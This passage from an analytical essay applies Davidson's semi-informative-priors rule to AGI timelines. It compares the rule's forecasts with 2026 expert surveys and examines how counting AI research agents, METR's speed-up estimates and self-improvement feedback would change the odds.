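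*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption.

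Comparing these answers with the rule requires extending it much further. Davidson assumed that the workforce would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4.3% afterwards. On that path, counting from the end of 2026, the rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2050 and 19% by 2100. Combining the experts' two medians gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

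The definitions differ as well. In the institute's survey, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is demanding, so the difference in definitions alone is unlikely to explain why the experts' probabilities are so much higher than the rule's.

Evidence about AI systems can account for the gap if it is strong enough. Moving from a 3% chance of AGI by October 2032 to a 50% chance requires evidence about thirty times as likely to appear if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Moving from 10% to 40% by 2050 requires a ratio of about six. The main disagreement is over whether the systems of 2026 provide evidence that strong, and counting researchers can't settle it.

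One such piece of evidence is the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. At 11% workforce growth, R takes 6.6 years to double, long enough for the length of task to double about eighteen times. The rule would give the same forecast if AI systems had stopped improving in 2020, provided the number of researchers had grown just as fast.

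A low probability from the rule is therefore no reason to dismiss a high forecast that uses AI's results on tests and short tasks. Such forecasts don't refute the rule, which is meant to be a starting point, and they may overestimate how easily success on those tasks carries over to everything else people do. Comparing a forecast with the rule shows how much of the forecast has to depend on that assumption.

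The gap may also come partly from inputs the rule leaves out. Rapid growth in compute has made AI systems more capable, but a count of researcher-years doesn't include it. In 2021, Davidson's separate forecast based on compute was already higher than his forecast based on researchers.

Davidson expected evidence about AI systems to change the forecast in both directions. The limits of existing systems lowered the near-term chances, but surveys of AI researchers and a draft study of compute by his colleague Ajeya Cotra gave higher probabilities than his for the coming decades. He also says his framework is less useful when one can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. His extreme example is that once Apple has announced the next iPhone's release date, there is no point in estimating it from past failures.

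It is doubtful that AI research has reached that stage. The length of tasks AI can complete gives a measurable trend, but nobody knows what length would amount to AGI, or whether one measure can capture every cognitive task. The rule is of little use to a forecaster who trusts the trend, but someone who thinks the trend could stall well before AGI has more reason to give a base rate some weight.

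The rule's median date for AGI is of little practical use. The rule gives AGI a 50% chance only after another 28.7 doublings of R, which would take about 190 years at 11% growth. Long before then, the workforce would have to exceed the human population. Even if everyone alive today worked on AI, that much research would take thousands of years. A starting chance of 1/100 would lower the requirement to 16.6 doublings, which would still take until 2136 at 11% growth.

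### Whether AGI has already arrived

All of these calculations assume that AGI won't exist at the end of 2026, which some people dispute. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports the model's scores on a test of unfamiliar interactive tasks as 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was, according to a September 2026 Expansión article headlined *AGI has arrived*.

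The rule uses Davidson's definition of AGI, which covers virtually every cognitive task, so a high score on one test doesn't meet it. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that, even when the agents OpenAI uses for its own research succeeded at tasks lasting four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks had needed human intervention. If people still have to step in that often in one of the fields AI companies have most reason to automate, AI probably can't yet do virtually everything else as well as a person.

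The definition of AGI also has to stay the same throughout the calculation. Davidson chose a starting chance of 1/300 a year for a very ambitious goal. An easier goal, such as matching people on a particular set of tests, should have had a higher starting chance and might already have been met. A forecaster can't use the low starting chance for the hard goal and then count reaching the easier one as success.

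If AGI in Davidson's sense already existed, that would be mildly surprising under the rule but wouldn't contradict it. From the standpoint of 1956, the rule gives a 37% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, assuming 11% growth and a starting chance of 1/300. The result is 64% with a starting chance of 1/100 and 15% with 1/1000, so an early success would be evidence for higher starting chances.

Uncertainty about whether AGI already exists can matter more than any of the workforce projections. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that it does, and otherwise accepts the central forecast, should put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 14.5%. If they were sure AGI doesn't exist yet and assumed that the workforce will grow by 40% a year for the next decade, they would get 10%.

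## Whether research by AI systems counts

The forecasts for the 2030s so far count only human researchers, but AI systems now do some of the work. A forecaster could leave that work out, count the human labour it replaces, count how much it speeds up research, or count every running copy of an AI system as a researcher.

### Four ways to count 30,000 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how much of the company's research Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Suppose they worked alongside 1,000 human researchers, a number chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

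There is some justification for leaving AI agents out of the research workforce. AI researchers have relied on software since 1956, and nobody counts compilers as researchers. The growth model already allows for the help that existing technology gives to new discoveries, through φ, so including the same help in the workforce would count it twice.

To count replaced labour, the forecaster asks how many extra people the company would need without the agents. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. If people would otherwise have done all of that work, and supervising the agents takes no time, then 1,000 people do the remaining 74%. Without the agents, the company would need 1,351 people to do all the work, so the agents replace about 350.

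The best evidence on the speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. AI's contribution alone would then make progress 1.72 times as fast, so 1,000 researchers would count as 1,720.

Counting copies gives far larger numbers. If each agent counts as one researcher, that adds 30,000 researchers. But a person works about 2,000 hours a year and an agent running day and night works 8,760, so the 30,000 agents work as many hours as 131,000 people.

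The last column of the table applies each multiplier to the whole field from the start of 2027, with 11% workforce growth and a starting chance of 1/300 a year.

| What the forecaster counts | Researcher-years added per year | Total as a multiple of human work | Chance of AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Human labour replaced | 350 | 1.35 | 5.9% |
| Speed-up in progress | 720 | 1.72 | 6.7% |
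| Each agent as one researcher | 30,000 | 31 | 17% |
| Hours that agents run | 131,000 | 132 | 22% |

The hours figure is nearly three times the 46,500 people that 11% growth implies for the entire field at the end of 2026. Counted by hours, one company's agents would raise cumulative effort, R, by almost 30% in a year, compared with 11% from all the world's human researchers.

Running time is a poor measure of work, because an agent can write in minutes a program that would take a person a day, or spend a day on an approach that a person would have dropped at once. Companies may also measure it differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. At that ratio, 30,000 agents running around the clock would imply a staff of about 29,000 people. The two companies probably define a running agent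 differently, and one total might include agents waiting for an experiment to finish while the other leaves them out.

Counting copies also leaves out how capable each copy is. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying the compute used to run models by a power of the models' capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They cite estimates that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so the same compute would supply roughly 11 to 120 times as much effective labour. Cunningham and colleagues caution that these estimates are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks.

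The speed-up fits Davidson's rule best, since the rule counts researcher-years only because they advance the field. The speed-up is also the hardest of the four to measure.

### How much research AI does

Anthropic's 26% comes from its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic applied the scale to its internal work records, including Slack messages. The share of work at level 4 or above rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

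Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Even perfect ratings would measure AI's share of tasks, which may differ greatly from its share of progress. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that such fractions don't reflect how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. If agents run a hundred minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, AI's share of the work rises without replacing any human labour. The figure of 350 replaced researchers could therefore be much too high. It could also be too low, because work at level 3 saves people time as well.

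METR looked at results instead of tasks. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent about eleven weeks interviewing employees and examining internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. They compared how fast the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

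Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, which allows for more than statistical error, and several of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later rate look more impressive. The 80% attributed to AI is very uncertain. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

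Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. It once argued that AI's effect on productivity would have to grow about tenfold before overall progress doubled. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. A later figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The estimated speed-up has therefore risen from well short of twofold to about twofold, although twofold is only the middle of a wide range.

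The 1.9 is the speedup in capabilities, which depend on training compute as well as research. If compute kept growing at its old pace, research must have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms had been adding another factor of three a year, and that the index rises with the logarithm of the two combined. Algorithmic progress would then have to be about three times as fast as before for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. Attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI lowers that factor to 2.7, and using 2.7 instead of 1.72 raises the table's forecast from 6.7% to about 8%.

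Self-reported gains are much larger. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its small sample, its wording and earlier research showing that people judge such gains badly.

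Even an accurate figure for each person's productivity would overstate the effect on progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would require researchers to work roughly 40 times as fast, ten times the gain Anthropic had observed. The post's author guesses that about five times as fast would be enough. On either estimate, a forecaster who entered researchers' speed-up into the rule would count a doubling of progress as a fivefold or fortyfold increase in labour.

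METR's 2025 trial of developers is a reason not to rely on impressions. It found that AI tools reduced the productivity of experienced open-source programmers, as Cunningham and colleagues report. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The tools had improved a great deal in between, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the trial was an experiment and the survey relied on people's own estimates.

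Counts of code have a related problem. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa, a METR researcher, used this growth to estimate how much AI had sped up research. One reply pointed out that if half of a researcher's time goes to other work that each piece of code requires, faster coding can at most double useful output. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

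OpenAI's evidence concerns individual tasks. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Even successful agents often needed human help on longer tasks. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

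Open-ended research would be a harder test. Agents might do all the engineering for a project, only for the scientists who posed the question to reject the result. The agents would then have replaced most of the hours of work, but not the part that makes a result valuable. If that happens often, any method that counts hours will greatly overstate AI's progress.

### What a larger workforce does to the forecast

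If AI multiplies effective labour by x from the start of 2027 and the human workforce keeps growing by 11% a year, R at the end of 2036 will be (1 + 1.84x) times its level at the end of 2026. With x = 1 that is 2.84, or 1.5 doublings. With x = 100 it is 185, or 7.5 doublings.

The table also shows two reasons why extra labour might count for less. In one column, λ is 0.5, so a hundredfold workforce gets only ten times as much done. In the other, researchers contribute a third of research effort and compute for experiments contributes the rest, so a hundredfold workforce raises total effort only 4.6-fold.

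| Effective labour multiplied by | Doublings of R by end of 2036 | Chance of AGI | Chance at λ = 0.5 | Chance if labour's share is a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 13% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 21% | 17% | 10% |

Even the hundredfold increase leaves AGI unlikely by 2036. Each doubling of the multiplier adds at most one doubling of R, and under the rule an even chance requires 28.7 more. A millionfold increase would raise the chance to only 42%.

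These figures apply the same multiplier to every researcher in the world. If AI made 5% of researchers ten times as productive and didn't affect the others, the average multiplier would be 1.45, and the chance of AGI would be about 6%.

On the other hand, AI labour is unlikely to stay at a fixed multiple of human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI systems' total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Suppose AI research labour equals that of the human research workforce at the end of 2026 and only triples each year after that. R would then double 12.5 times by the end of 2036, and the chance of AGI would be 30%. Once AI supplies most of the research labour, R grows about as fast as AI labour does, even if the human workforce grows slowly.

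The amount that identical copies add to research depends heavily on how much they duplicate one another's work, which nobody seems to have measured well. Human researchers differ in what they have studied and which ideas they like, but 30,000 copies of Claude share the same training, so if one misses an idea, the others may well miss it too. At λ = 0.5 the copies would get as much done as 173 researchers who never duplicated work, and at λ = 0.75 as much as about 2,300. A company can reduce duplication by giving each copy a different task and letting them share results, which is easier to arrange with copies than with people at rival laboratories. Economists' estimates of λ come from human researchers and may be too high or too low for copies.

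A shortage of compute may be the tighter limit. Extra agents can suggest and program more experiments, but running those experiments takes compute, and so does running the agents. OpenAI's report contains an indirect sign that compute is already scarce. When new security rules cut the computing time used for work on its Astra model by 59% in a week, increased use by other models took up about 85% of the freed time. Its researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

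### When AI speeds up its own improvement

So far the size of the AI workforce has not depended on the technology level, A. But better algorithms make AI systems that do research more capable and cheaper to run, and those systems then find even better algorithms.

In the extreme case, AI systems do all the research and their effective number rises in proportion to A. Since A = kR^m, the number of researcher-years added each year is proportional to R^m. If m is 1, R grows by a constant percentage each year. If m is below 1, that percentage falls over time, and if m is above 1, each doubling of R takes less time than the last.

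Suppose m is 2, which corresponds to φ = 0.5, and the AI workforce starts out equal to the human workforce of 2026. R begins at 9.6 years of work by that workforce. The first doubling takes 4.8 years, the next 2.4 and the one after that 1.2, so infinitely many doublings fit into 9.6 years. For other values of m above 1, the total time is 9.6/(m − 1) years. A workforce that started ten times as large would take a tenth of that time.

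Unless AGI is impossible, the rule then makes AGI certain by a particular date. The chance of AGI within d more doublings is d/(28.7 + d), which approaches 1 as d increases without limit. But at m = 2, the chance is still only 29% one day before that date, and about half of all the probability falls in the final second. No research project makes billions of years' worth of progress in a second, so the assumptions must fail long before then, and the certainty comes only from applying the formula where it no longer holds.

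People still do much of the research, so effective labour rises less than proportionally with A. If effective labour rises with A to the power β (beta), R runs away when mβ is above 1. At β = 0.5, for example, m would have to be above 2.

Counting only human effort doesn't avoid the problem. With λ = 1, a workforce whose productivity rises with A^β makes progress at a rate proportional to L × A^β × A^φ, where L is now the number of people. AI's help therefore raises the exponent on A from φ to φ + β. If that exponent reaches 1, each doubling of human effort no longer brings a fixed percentage gain, and Davidson's first premise fails. This happens when mβ reaches 1, just short of the point at which R runs away if AI labour counts.

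### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI had reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration, where progress keeps speeding up even if the human workforce and the supply of compute stop growing.

Cunningham and colleagues take r, the returns to research, to be 1, so a doubling of research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make research at least twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that a 2026 Claude model made them four times as productive. If the gain was zero in early 2025 and the fourfold gain is spread over 16 points, productivity rose by about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting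 stronger.

Their fourfold figure is very likely too high, as they acknowledge. If the true gain was twofold, the increase is only 4.4% per point. But the conclusion also depends heavily on r, which could easily be off by a factor of two. If r is 2, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, and a fourfold gain would be just enough to reach it. With a twofold gain, r would have to be about 3.5, slightly beyond the range consistent with the growth rates of efficiency and research inputs.

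An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. METR's report came out after this calculation, and a twofold speed-up is stronger evidence of feedback than anything Cunningham and colleagues had. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation would put fully automated AI development less than a year away. But the speed-up happened while Anthropic's staff and computing resources were growing, so it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without that growth. METR saw no major obstacle to further gains over the next twelve months, but said it wasn't confident in this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

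Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, but AI could then improve nothing further. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

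They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI might become far better than people at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at work that is hard to check. This is a problem for Davidson's second premise, that equal percentage rises in A are equally likely to bring AGI. Ten doublings of efficiency from automated tuning may bring less progress toward AGI than ten doublings did in the past, when people worked on every part of the problem.

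### Assuming AGI in order to predict it

Counting AI systems as full substitutes for human researchers comes close to assuming that AGI has already been reached. Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. Davidson's definition of AGI applies the same standard to virtually all cognitive tasks, not just research.

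AI research takes mathematics, programming, planning, writing and judgement about which questions are worth asking. A system that could do all of it might still be worse than people at teaching children or negotiating a contract, so full automation of AI research isn't quite AGI. But it would leave few cognitive tasks out of reach, and the automated researchers could work on those. Anyone who assumes that such systems will exist in 2027 misuses the rule if they take from it a 21% chance of AGI by 2036, because on that assumption the chance should be far higher.

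Partial automation avoids this circularity. If AI does a fraction f of the work that people used to do, at negligible cost, and people move to the remaining tasks, the same number of people can do 1/(1 − f) times as much. At f = 26%, this gives the multiplier of 1.35 for replaced labour. The multiplier reaches 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90%, and 100 when it does 99%.

The multipliers in the forecast therefore differ in how much they assume. A forecaster can double the workforce and raise the chance of AGI from 5% to 7% while supposing that AI still can't do half of what researchers do. Nothing about that is circular, and METR criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The 13% forecast is harder to defend as a base rate, because only a tenth of a varied job remains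 for people. For the 21% forecast, only a hundredth remains. (Very fast or numerous agents could raise the multiplier further by doing their own tasks more thoroughly, but the tasks left to people would still limit the gain.)

Even a twofold multiplier uses information that Davidson's approach deliberately leaves out. Someone who finds out that AI has doubled the speed of research has learned a good deal about what AI systems can do, and should change their estimate of how close AGI is, probably by more than the two percentage points that come from counting the extra researcher-years.
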